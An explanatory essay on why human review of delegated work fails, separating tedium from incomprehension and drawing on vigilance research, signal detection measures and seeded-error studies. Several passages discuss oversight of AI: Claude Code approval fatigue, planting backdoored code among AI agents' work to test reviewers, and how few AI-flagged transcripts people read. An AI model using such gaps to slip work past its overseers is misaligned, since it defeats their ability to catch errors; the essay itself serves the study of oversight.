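# Why human oversight fails: tedious work versus work the reviewer cannot judge

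## Two reasons a human check stops working

In human oversight of delegated work, a reviewer checks what a machine or another person has done and can stop or change the result, before it takes effect or soon after. Whoever delegates the task keeps some responsibility for how it turns out. Control rooms, hospitals, banks and software teams all use such checks. A check is worthwhile only if the reviewer finds a reasonable share of the errors, and a reviewer might fail to do so for two quite different reasons.

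Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, a prompt appears before each command or file change, and the programmer approves or refuses. The programmer knows what a command that deletes a folder does, but the hundredth prompt of the day looks like the ninety-nine before it, so they click "approve" without paying close attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, since Anthropic points out that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive reviewer might approve just as many.

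Suppose a research manager has to approve a long proof in a branch of mathematics she never studied before her company builds a product on it. She has a free week and a quiet room, and she wants to get it right. She reads every line, but a false step would look to her like any other.

The programmer's case is a tedium failure, in which errors pass because a reviewer who could have found them did not look closely. The manager's is an incomprehension failure, in which errors pass because the reviewer could not have recognised them even with full effort and ample time. The cases differ in how the reviewer's working detection rate, the share of errors they catch in ordinary conditions, compares with their ceiling detection rate, the share they catch when fresh, unhurried and rewarded for finding errors. The programmer has a high ceiling but works far below it. The manager is already at her ceiling,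 which is close to zero. If a reviewer misses errors because they get ten seconds for a ten-minute job, that is also a tedium failure, even though they are rushed rather than bored, because they would find the errors with the full ten minutes.

### Bainbridge's control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, describes both failures. Bainbridge argues that once engineers have automated everything they can, people are left with an arbitrary set of tasks. The main ones are watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, stepping in or calling someone more experienced.

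Citing experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. So a reviewer can fail at tedious work without being lazy. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge also found problems with the obvious fixes. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to look, but she remarked that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

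She thought the other problem more serious. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then tells the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment, for instance in a batch process whose variables must follow a set path over time. Training or a special display can supply that knowledge. A problem that is harder to fix arises when engineers can specify the decisions fully. A computer then makes them faster than a person can, on more dimensions and with more exact criteria, so no operator can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for those decisions, the operator has no basis for judging whether they are acceptable,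 and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit rests on experiments, while the claim that the reviewer's task is impossible rests on reasoning. It depends on the premise that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. That seems right for much control-room work but is false for plenty of other work. For example, someone who cannot pick a lock can still see whether the door is open.

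She proposed a different remedy for each problem. Where an operator must notice a rare event quickly, she wanted artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Where an operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even at some loss of efficiency. She also saw that operators who only monitor lose the skill that monitoring requires, so a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one after years of it. She reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on skills their next generation of operators would never acquire. She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible".

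### Why people hand work over

We can't predict which failure will occur from a person's reason for handing work to AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, explain people's willingness to delegate to AI by four factors: their motivation for doing the task, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the machine. Whether the person can judge the finished work is a separate question. They may or may not be able to, whether the work is dull or hard, which gives four combinations.

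| | Able to check the result | Unable to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Bored when handing over** | A programmer approves routine commands. The danger is a tedium failure. | A biologist tired of cleaning spreadsheets hands them over, and the machine fills the gaps with a statistical method she never learned. The danger is an incomprehension failure. |
| **Baffled when handing over** | A ward manager cannot devise a rota for forty nurses but can compare a finished one with the rules, line by line. The danger is a tedium failure. | A manager approves a proof in a field she never studied. The danger is an incomprehension failure. |

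The biologist's case is the one most likely to mislead an organisation, including the biologist herself. She delegated the work because it bored her, and it had always seemed easy, so nobody thinks to ask whether she can still judge it in the form in which it comes back.

Most of what we know about why people want to automate tasks comes from surveys. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers who wanted at least a moderate amount of automation for a task could tick any of six reasons. The most common was freeing up time for higher-value work, ticked in 69.4% of these responses. Repetitive or tedious work and better quality were each ticked in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. Workers could also tick "complicated or difficult", but Shao and colleagues do not list it among the common reasons. In a company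 survey, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also said they want AI to take over boring routine work, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

The evidence for boredom over difficulty is weaker than it looks, because the design of the larger survey favours that result. Workers rated a task only after confirming that they had done it before, so the survey excluded work that people hand over because they could never do it. Workers also disagreed widely about the same task. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much automation people wanted. A job description is therefore a poor guide to why a particular person delegates.

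Difficulty plays a larger part among software developers. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft and found that openness to AI support rose equally with how demanding and how valuable a task was (a standardised coefficient of 0.12 for each). Tedium also played a part. One developer wanted to be rid of boilerplate code and test cases, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Such work belongs in the top left cell of the table.

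Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, then graded the written answers of 448 developers from that survey by how much independence each would allow the AI. In 74% of the answers, the AI had no role, only gave advice, or produced work that needed the developer's approval before taking effect. How demanding a task was did not predict the overall grade, but it did predict one step on the scale, from required approval to an optional veto (odds ratio 1.20). Developers were somewhat more willing to give up required approval when the work was more demanding. However, demanding work is not necessarily beyond the developer's ability. Both papers also draw on the same survey at one company, so they count as one piece of evidence.

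Some people delegate because they trust the machine, a reason the table does not list. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about everyday and work scenarios. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. Average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent alone and 3.43 for a human-AI team, so respondents apparently expect the human to add something. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the open answers as a preference for letting the machine do much of the work while a person keeps the final say. That may be right, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 codable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a veto.

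None of these researchers measured whether the respondents could have judged the finished work, which is the half of the table that matters more to someone setting up a check.

### A notation for checking

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study how to pay people who check AI output, and their notation suits both failures. The machine errs on an item with probability *p*. The reviewer spends effort *e*, from 0 (pass on the machine's output unread) to 1 (full effort). If the machine has erred, the reviewer catches and corrects the error with probability *q(e)*. The final output is wrong only when the machine errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q(e)*), so

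final accuracy = 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*).

The working detection rate is *q(e)* at the reviewer's usual effort, and the ceiling detection rate is *q*(1). A tedium failure occurs when *q*(1) is high but effort is low, and an incomprehension failure occurs when *q*(1) is low, whatever the effort. Yin and colleagues assume that *q*(1) = 1, meaning that a reviewer who tries hard enough catches everything. This is a natural simplification for their payment schemes, but it excludes incomprehension failures such as the research manager and her proof.

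Suppose a machine processes 10,000 items with *p* = 0.02, which makes 200 errors, and the reviewer catches 14% of them. Human testers had a similar rate when they stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a blog that covered the change to Claude Code's default. The reviewer catches 28 errors and misses 172, so final accuracy is 1 − 0.02 × 0.86 = 98.28%, against 98% with no reviewer. Anyone who looks only at the high final accuracy may not notice that the review added just 0.28 percentage points.

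The 14% leaves open which failure has occurred. The share of errors that get through, 1 − *q(e)*, splits into a part that more effort would recover, *q*(1) − *q(e)*, and a part that it would not, 1 − *q*(1). Here are three reviewers who all catch 28 errors of 200:

| Ceiling *q*(1) | Missed, but findable with full effort | Missed, and not findable by this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 152 | 20 |
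| 0.50 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.16 | 4 | 168 |

Shorter shifts or better pay could in principle prevent 152 errors for the first reviewer's organisation, but only four for the last reviewer's. The middle row is probably the most realistic, because errors in the same batch of work differ. A reviewer may be able to spot every wrong date in a contract but none of the clauses that a court would refuse to enforce, in which case a single check suffers from both failures.

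### Hits and false alarms

The formula counts the errors a reviewer catches but not the sound items they wrongly reject. Psychologists who study detection track both, calling an objection to a bad item a hit and an objection to a good item a false alarm. They use the two rates to work out the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell bad items from good, and their criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before objecting.

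The usual measures are *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) for sensitivity and *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] for the criterion. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.14) is −1.08 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33. A *d′* of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell good from bad at all. A higher *c* means a greater reluctance to object. With the same 200 bad items and 9,800 good ones, four reviewers might do as follows:

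| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some ability, slow to object | 28 (14%) | 98 (1%) | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Same ability, quicker to object | 97 (49%) | 980 (10%) | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| Guesses, objects to 14% of items | 28 (14%) | 1,372 (14%) | 0 | 1.08 |
| Guesses, objects to half of items | 100 (50%) | 4,900 (50%) | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who is slow to object and the one who objects to 14% of items at random have the same catch rate. But 22% of the slow reviewer's objections (28 of 126) are to real errors, compared with 2% of the random reviewer's, which is the same as the error rate across all items. The reviewer who rejects half of all items at random has the best catch rate of the four. An organisation that rewards reviewers for catching errors and never counts false alarms can therefore raise its catch rate without any reviewer understanding the work.

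In an incomprehension failure, the reviewer has low sensitivity even at full effort, meaning they have trouble telling good work from bad. Failures from low effort are harder to classify, because a tired reviewer may notice fewer problems, or may notice as many as before but want more evidence before reporting one.

The same ambiguity affects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A reviewer may examine an item, have a doubt and accept the output anyway, which means they have raised their criterion, or they may not examine the item at all and so lose their sensitivity to its errors. The term also doesn't specify why reviewers rely on the machine. The programmer does so because checking is dull, and the research manager because she has no other basis for judgment.

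## How to tell which failure you have

To tell a tedium failure from an incomprehension failure, an organisation has to measure the same reviewers twice, once in their ordinary work and once in conditions that let them do their best. The full procedure is:

1. Seed errors that resemble natural ones into ordinary work, and count how many the reviewers catch.
2. Test the same reviewers when they are fresh, with ample time and a reward for finding errors. Count their objections to clean items too.
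3. Plot detection against position in the session.
4. Compare the time spent on each item with the least time needed to read it.
5. Compare novices with experts.

Steps 1 and 2 give the working and ceiling detection rates, and the diagnosis depends on the gap between them. Steps 3 to 5 take less effort and help explain the gap.

### Measuring the working rate

A seeded error is a known error deliberately added to the work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the normal workflow of an urban hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The mammograms carried fictitious names, and 50 of them showed confirmed cancers. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers, and none reported recognising a test case.

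Much of this design carries over to other work. The clean cases gave a false-alarm rate on items whose status was certain. The researchers also kept the test cases out of the official records, and a fault seeded in software or payments likewise needs to be reliably removed before it takes effect. They planted cases slowly, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% of mammograms to about 1%. The pace matters because people miss more of what they rarely see, and a reviewer who finds an error in every tenth item is no longer doing the ordinary job. If errors naturally occur in one item per thousand and the organisation is willing to double that rate, seeding 50 errors takes about 50,000 items.

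Airports can seed test items faster because software inserts them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, has X-ray machines that project fake guns and explosives onto images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the system.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to run similar tests, such as planting a code change with a hidden backdoor among the work of their AI agents. In November 2026 they knew of no published test like this on the companies' human reviewers. They propose spreading the flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the AI monitors and the people. That would measure the whole system but reveal little about the reviewers. At Anthropic, AI monitors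 flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, so almost no planted flaw would reach a person. To diagnose its reviewers, a company would have to plant flaws in the items they open.

### Measuring the ceiling

In the test session, reviewers look for errors of the same kind and difficulty as the seeded ones. Paying them for each error they catch gives them a reason to try but also a reason to object to everything, so the organisation should deduct something for each false alarm.

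Evans and colleagues ran a similar session. Nine months after the first phase, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed at work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The researchers blame the misses at work on the rarity of cancer. A person who seldom sees a cancer stops searching sooner and wants more evidence before reporting one, which is usually a sensible way to treat rare events. The researchers doubt that low motivation was the cause, because the radiologists believed they were looking at real patients. So a gap between the two rates shows that reviewers could catch more, but boredom may not be the reason they don't.

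Step 2 includes clean items because a warned reviewer objects more readily. In Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 31 airport screeners inspected some bags as they would at work and were told to pass others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. Under the second instruction, 21 of them became noticeably stricter. Their detection rate for threats they knew from training rose from 79% to 90%, but their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the threat. Apparently, they were no better at finding threats but needed less evidence to object.

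This can distort the diagnosis. The reviewer described earlier, with a *d′* of 1.25, catches 14% of errors with 1% false alarms, or 49% with 10%. If the lower figures came from ordinary work and the higher ones from the test session, about 40% of the misses would look recoverable, even though the reviewer's ability to tell good from bad had not changed. The organisation could get those extra catches, but only with 882 more false alarms in every 10,000 items.

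The simplest safeguard is to compare detection rates only when the false-alarm rates are similar. When they differ, *d′* is the usual correction, but Sterchi and colleagues found that it misleads in baggage screening. It fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar threats when the screeners became stricter, as if they had become worse at the job. The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much among bad items as among clean ones. Threats probably vary more, since some are obvious and others obscure. An alternative measure allows for this:

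*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence for clean items divided by the spread for bad items. When *s* is 1, the formula gives *d′*. With *s* at 0.6, *d*ₐ barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). For X-ray inspection, the researchers recommend calculating *d*ₐ, with *s* at 0.5, as well as *d′*.

### Two worked cases

Suppose two teams each catch 7 of 50 seeded errors at work. In the test session, Team A catches 40 of 50 and Team B catches 9 of 50, and neither team's false-alarm rate changes. The share of misses due to inattention is

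(ceiling − working) / (1 − working).

For Team A this is (0.80 − 0.14)/0.86, or about 77%. For Team B it is (0.18 − 0.14)/0.86, or about 5%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Working rate (95% confidence interval) | 14% (7% to 26%) | 14% (7% to 26%) |
| Ceiling rate | 80% (67% to 89%) | 18% (10% to 31%) |
| Share of misses due to inattention | 77% (59% to 87%) | 5% (below zero to 20%) |

Team B's interval extends below zero because a team with no real gap could, by chance, score lower in the test session than at work. Still, 50 errors per session are enough to diagnose both teams. Most of Team A's misses are tedium failures, while at least four-fifths of Team B's are probably incomprehension failures.

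Mixed cases need more data. If a third team catches 7 of 50 errors at work and 25 of 50 in the test, inattention explains an estimated 42% of the misses at work, with an interval from 22% to 57%. With 150 errors in each session and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 31% and 51%. These intervals treat the errors as independent, so an organisation needs a larger sample if a few reviewers see most of the errors or if many errors follow one pattern.

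For the mammograms, the formula gives (0.88 − 0.70)/0.30, or 60%. This counts the whole improvement in the test session as recovered inattention, though rarity or a lower bar for objecting may explain part of it.

### Position, time and expertise

If reviewers catch fewer errors as the session goes on, that points to a tedium failure, because their knowledge doesn't decline over an afternoon. The seeded errors should appear in random order, or a run of hard ones near the end will look like fatigue. Fifty errors are too few for a detailed curve. Splitting the session into quarters leaves about 12 errors per quarter, and a 50% catch rate on 12 errors has an uncertainty interval from about 25% to 75%. Comparing the first half with the second is more realistic.

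A miss rate that stays flat over a session does not rule out a tedium failure. The reviewer may have been inattentive from the start, or the errors may be too rare to keep anyone searching for long. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes the rarity problem from the one in classic vigilance experiments, where a signal appears briefly and a distracted observer misses it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so misses due to rarity need not increase over the session.

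A short review time can prove that the reviewer did not read the item. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word contract takes 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been answering email or reading without understanding. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers whether assertions, lines of code that state what a function's result must satisfy, were correct. They used a similar cut-off, discarding answers that took under 20 seconds, but this removed only 18 of 737. Programmers who spotted a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it, a difference too small to separate careful answers from careless ones.

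If experts catch far more than novices under the same conditions, missing knowledge probably explains some of the novices' misses. Comparing how well one group catches familiar and unfamiliar errors can also reveal missing knowledge. At the same 9% false-alarm rate, the screeners in the baggage study caught 79% of the threats they knew from training but only 58% of new ones. Inattention would not explain the difference, since both kinds of threat appeared in the same session.

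Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the experts may be as inattentive as the novices, or the errors may be too hard for either group to detect. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy. Participants recognised 49% of the faulty assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. For one function, 10% recognised the faulty assertion and 8% rejected the correct one, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They spent over two minutes on the average question, so inability seems a likelier explanation than inattention for that function. But everyone received the same $12 gift card regardless of performance, so the experiment didn't measure the best they could do.

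### Programmers and a faulty coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to do with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks. For another two, its code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the last two, the defect was visible, because the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants could not see what the checks tested, but knew they covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second.

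Overall, participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The intervals in the table are approximate and somewhat too narrow because most participants contributed two tasks, which the calculation treats as independent.

| Group | Silent defects resolved | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 27.8% (10 of 36) | 16% to 44% |
| Round two, after feedback | 51.4% (18 of 35) | 36% to 67% |
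| Beginners (6 people) | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 39.1% | 26% to 54% |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57.1% | 33% to 79% |
| Straight after a visible failure | 50% (12 of 24) | 31% to 69% |
| One correct task later | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 2% to 38% |

The improvement between rounds suggests that inattention caused some of the first-round misses. The same people, using the same tools, resolved nearly twice the share of defects once they had seen their results. One said the feedback suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". If the feedback explains the whole gain, about a third of the first-round misses were recoverable, by the formula above, but practice may explain some of the gain. Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds (about 91% of tasks), but they were better at recognising a defect in the second. About half of the silent defects still got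 through in that round, even though participants now had reason to expect them.

The drop from 50% to 9.1% also looks like a lapse in attention, since nobody loses programming skill during one task. A visible failure may put people on guard until the agent next gets something right. But the 9.1% comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants who had already met a visible failure resolved 40% of silent defects, against 38.9% for those who had not. The effect, which Dissanayake and colleagues call suggestive, appears only when they separate tasks by how recently the failure occurred.

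Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is consistent with closer reading finding more defects, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairs. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% in the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Keystroke counts would therefore have been a poor measure of effort. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

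The results by skill level suggest that the problem was ability, although the beginners' 16.7% amounts to about two defects. The differences between tasks are better evidence. Nine of 12 participants resolved a billing defect where the code ignored refunds. Only one of 12 resolved a timetable defect, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants spent longer on the timetable task on average (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so haste probably doesn't explain the difference.

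The researchers also traced how far participants got with each silent defect, so the 43 failures can be roughly split into three groups. In six, participants relied on the automatic checks alone, which suggests inattention. In 14, they did more relevant work but tested for the wrong problem, misread a result that exposed the defect, or saw the defect and failed to fix it. These failures look more like limits of ability. In the other 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A programmer might do that from lack of interest or from not knowing what else to test. Distinguishing between these causes would require a ceiling test, which the study did not include.

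### How the diagnosis goes wrong

Seeded errors that are too easy can make an incomprehension failure look like a tedium failure. Suppose a team reviews contracts, and the tester plants wrong dates and misspelt names. Rested, well-paid reviewers find nearly all of them, so the organisation concludes that tedium is the problem and shortens their shifts. Unenforceable clauses still get through because nobody on the team can recognise them.

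Results depend heavily on which errors the tester plants, as experiments with AI reviewers show. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that almost every system detected errors planted in scientific papers more often the more severe they were. One system caught about half of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and seven errors were missed by all the systems. For all seven, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A tester who only inserts mistakes would not discover this weakness. It is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

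The same problem affects the simulated scam emails that companies send to their own staff. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a low click rate may only mean that the emails were too easy to spot, and its guide (NIST, 2023) explains how to rate each email's difficulty so that testers can account for it. The TSA replaces the fictional threat images that screeners nearly always spot and re-examines those they often miss, in case the images are unrealistic.

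Real errors that were discovered later make better seeds than invented ones. Some of the planted mammograms were scans that radiologists had originally passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. But even a collection of real errors leaves out those that nobody discovered, so the ceiling it gives is probably too high.

Reviewers may also realise they are being tested. In 2015 a contractor repeated the TSA's covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them, and screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how screeners could spot the local tests. At one airport the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint, and at another a screener said colleagues often recognised the bag because staff used the same one every time. When reviewers recognise a test, the measured working rate is too high and a tedium failure looks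 smaller than it is.

Organisations often look at approval rates because they already have them. But as with Claude Code's prompts, a high rate does not prove carelessness. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 200 errors, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of items. The reviewer who catches only 28 errors and raises 98 false alarms approves 98.7%. A third reviewer, who rejects 14% of items at random, approves 86% and might look the most careful.

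An observer's explanation of why a reviewer missed something is also unreliable. TSA testers had to attribute each failed test to the screener lacking knowledge, lacking skill, or giving a procedure too little importance. These categories are close to the distinction between incomprehension and inattention. The testers GAO watched chose the same cause for most failures, and told GAO that they picked it by default after ruling out the other two.

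Reviewers' own confidence is no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 tasks where programmers left a silent defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In round one, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results made little difference to their confidence in round two. Kaufman and Murali found the same pattern, with average confidence close to 4 out of 5 whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding an incomplete explanation to an assertion raised confidence without improving accuracy. Someone who skims the work and someone who reads every line but cannot recognise the fault can both feel sure, because neither sees a fault. Their confidence therefore does not show which failure has occurred, or whether one has.

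Asking how thoroughly someone checked is somewhat more useful. Sixteen of the programmers caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Programmers who generally gave themselves high marks did not spend more time on the tasks or run more tests than those who gave themselves low marks.

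## What tedium does to reviewers who could check

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. The observers were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Most research since then has, like his, studied the effect of time on the task. But capable reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare, or because the machine they supervise hardly ever seems to fail.

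### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the radar watch. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Observers had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

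*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on how people watch for rare events, describes a two-hour task in which accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Other tasks produced a similar curve. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. However, the curve is a group average, and individuals rarely follow it closely (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A half-hour limit on shifts will therefore be too long for some reviewers and needlessly short for others.

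A break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, report that telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev reports more mixed results from urging. In one two-hour condition, observers were also waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply. In another, Mackworth told observers to be on high alert and expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. The aircraft entered the zone after an hour, but the instruction made no difference.

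The two accounts are compatible if the telephone call helped by breaking the monotony, and Klein and Feltmate class it as an interruption, like the rest break. But a call telling someone to "try harder" is both an interruption and an appeal, so we can't tell from the result which of them worked. The danger-zone briefing is a better test of an appeal alone, and it failed. A manager's reminder at the start of a shift of how much the reviewers' work matters will probably not help much.

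### What changes during a long watch

A falling hit rate has at least three possible causes. Observers may lose sensitivity, they may adopt a stricter criterion, or they may look away or think about something else. If sensitivity falls, a tired reviewer is less able to find errors until they have rested. In the other two cases, the reviewer can still find errors but is not using that ability.

Hit rates alone are not enough to distinguish these causes. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of errors when fresh and 69% an hour later. The table shows how each cause would affect the other measures.

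| Reviewer's state | Hits | False alarms | False alarms expected in 50 clean items | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 2.3% | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 0.3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 6.7% | 3.3 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 0.9 | 2.58 | 0.79 |

The evidence is all in the false alarms, and 50 items produce too few of them to tell an expected 0.3 from an expected 0.9. In the last row, the reviewer judges every item they look at exactly as well as before, but the formulas give both a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn that periods of inattention are hard to distinguish from those two changes happening together.

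In many vigilance experiments people make almost no false alarms from the start, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. If false alarms are already at zero, only hits can fall. Because *z*(0) is infinite, an analyst has to replace a false-alarm rate of zero with a small figure such as 1% to calculate *d′*. If the reviewer's hit rate then drops from 84% to 69%, the calculated *d′* drops from 3.33 to 2.83, even if only the criterion changed.

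Partly for this reason, the dispute has lasted more than sixty years. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor attributed it to lost sensitivity. By the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had proposed as a compromise that sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a measured loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none.

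Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that such losses of sensitivity could be an artefact of low false-alarm rates. As Klein and Feltmate recount, they asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, which named creatures without four legs but similar enough to the targets to attract false alarms. Comparing responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity held steady. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either. Klein and Feltmate agree that the 2016 paper passed over much of the earlier research, and they think it goes too far in rejecting lost sensitivity in every situation.

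A newer method works even when false alarms are rare. It varies the size of the signal and plots detection against size. Lost sensitivity flattens the curve, a stricter criterion shifts it sideways, and lapses of attention make people miss even the largest signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults this way and found all three changes. But McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used the same method with 356 people, on a fast task with visual noise designed to bring out a loss of sensitivity. They found stricter criteria and more lapses, but decisive evidence against lost sensitivity. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to a badly specified model.

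In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) made people answer "short" or "long" for every image in a stream, so that a failure to answer could not be mistaken for a "no". Again the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not change. People also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the shift in criterion.

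The recent evidence therefore favours the view that people keep the ability to tell signals from non-signals but use it less. This is encouraging for fixing tedium failures, since the reviewer still has the necessary knowledge. The main reservation is that nearly all of these tasks involve simple visual judgements. Checking a contract or code involves reasoning, and the decline there may be smaller. In a more cognitive monitoring task, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* reports more lapses over time but only a modest effect on people's answers.

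### Too much effort or too little

Psychologists also disagree about why people's attention or willingness to respond changes. On the overload view, watching for rare, faint signals is hard work that uses up mental resources only rest can restore. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which harder tasks brought steeper declines in performance and sleep loss made the declines worse. On the underload view, too little happens to hold people's interest, so their minds wander. People do report more mind-wandering as a task goes on, and some experiments found that they performed better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task.

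One of these views implies making a dull review job easier, and the other implies making it more demanding. Both might be right, at different levels of mental load. One study found a clear decline at low and high load but none in between, although other studies have not always reproduced this. Another possibility is that the supply of resources never shrinks, and people may gradually give the task less as they keep weighing it against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about.

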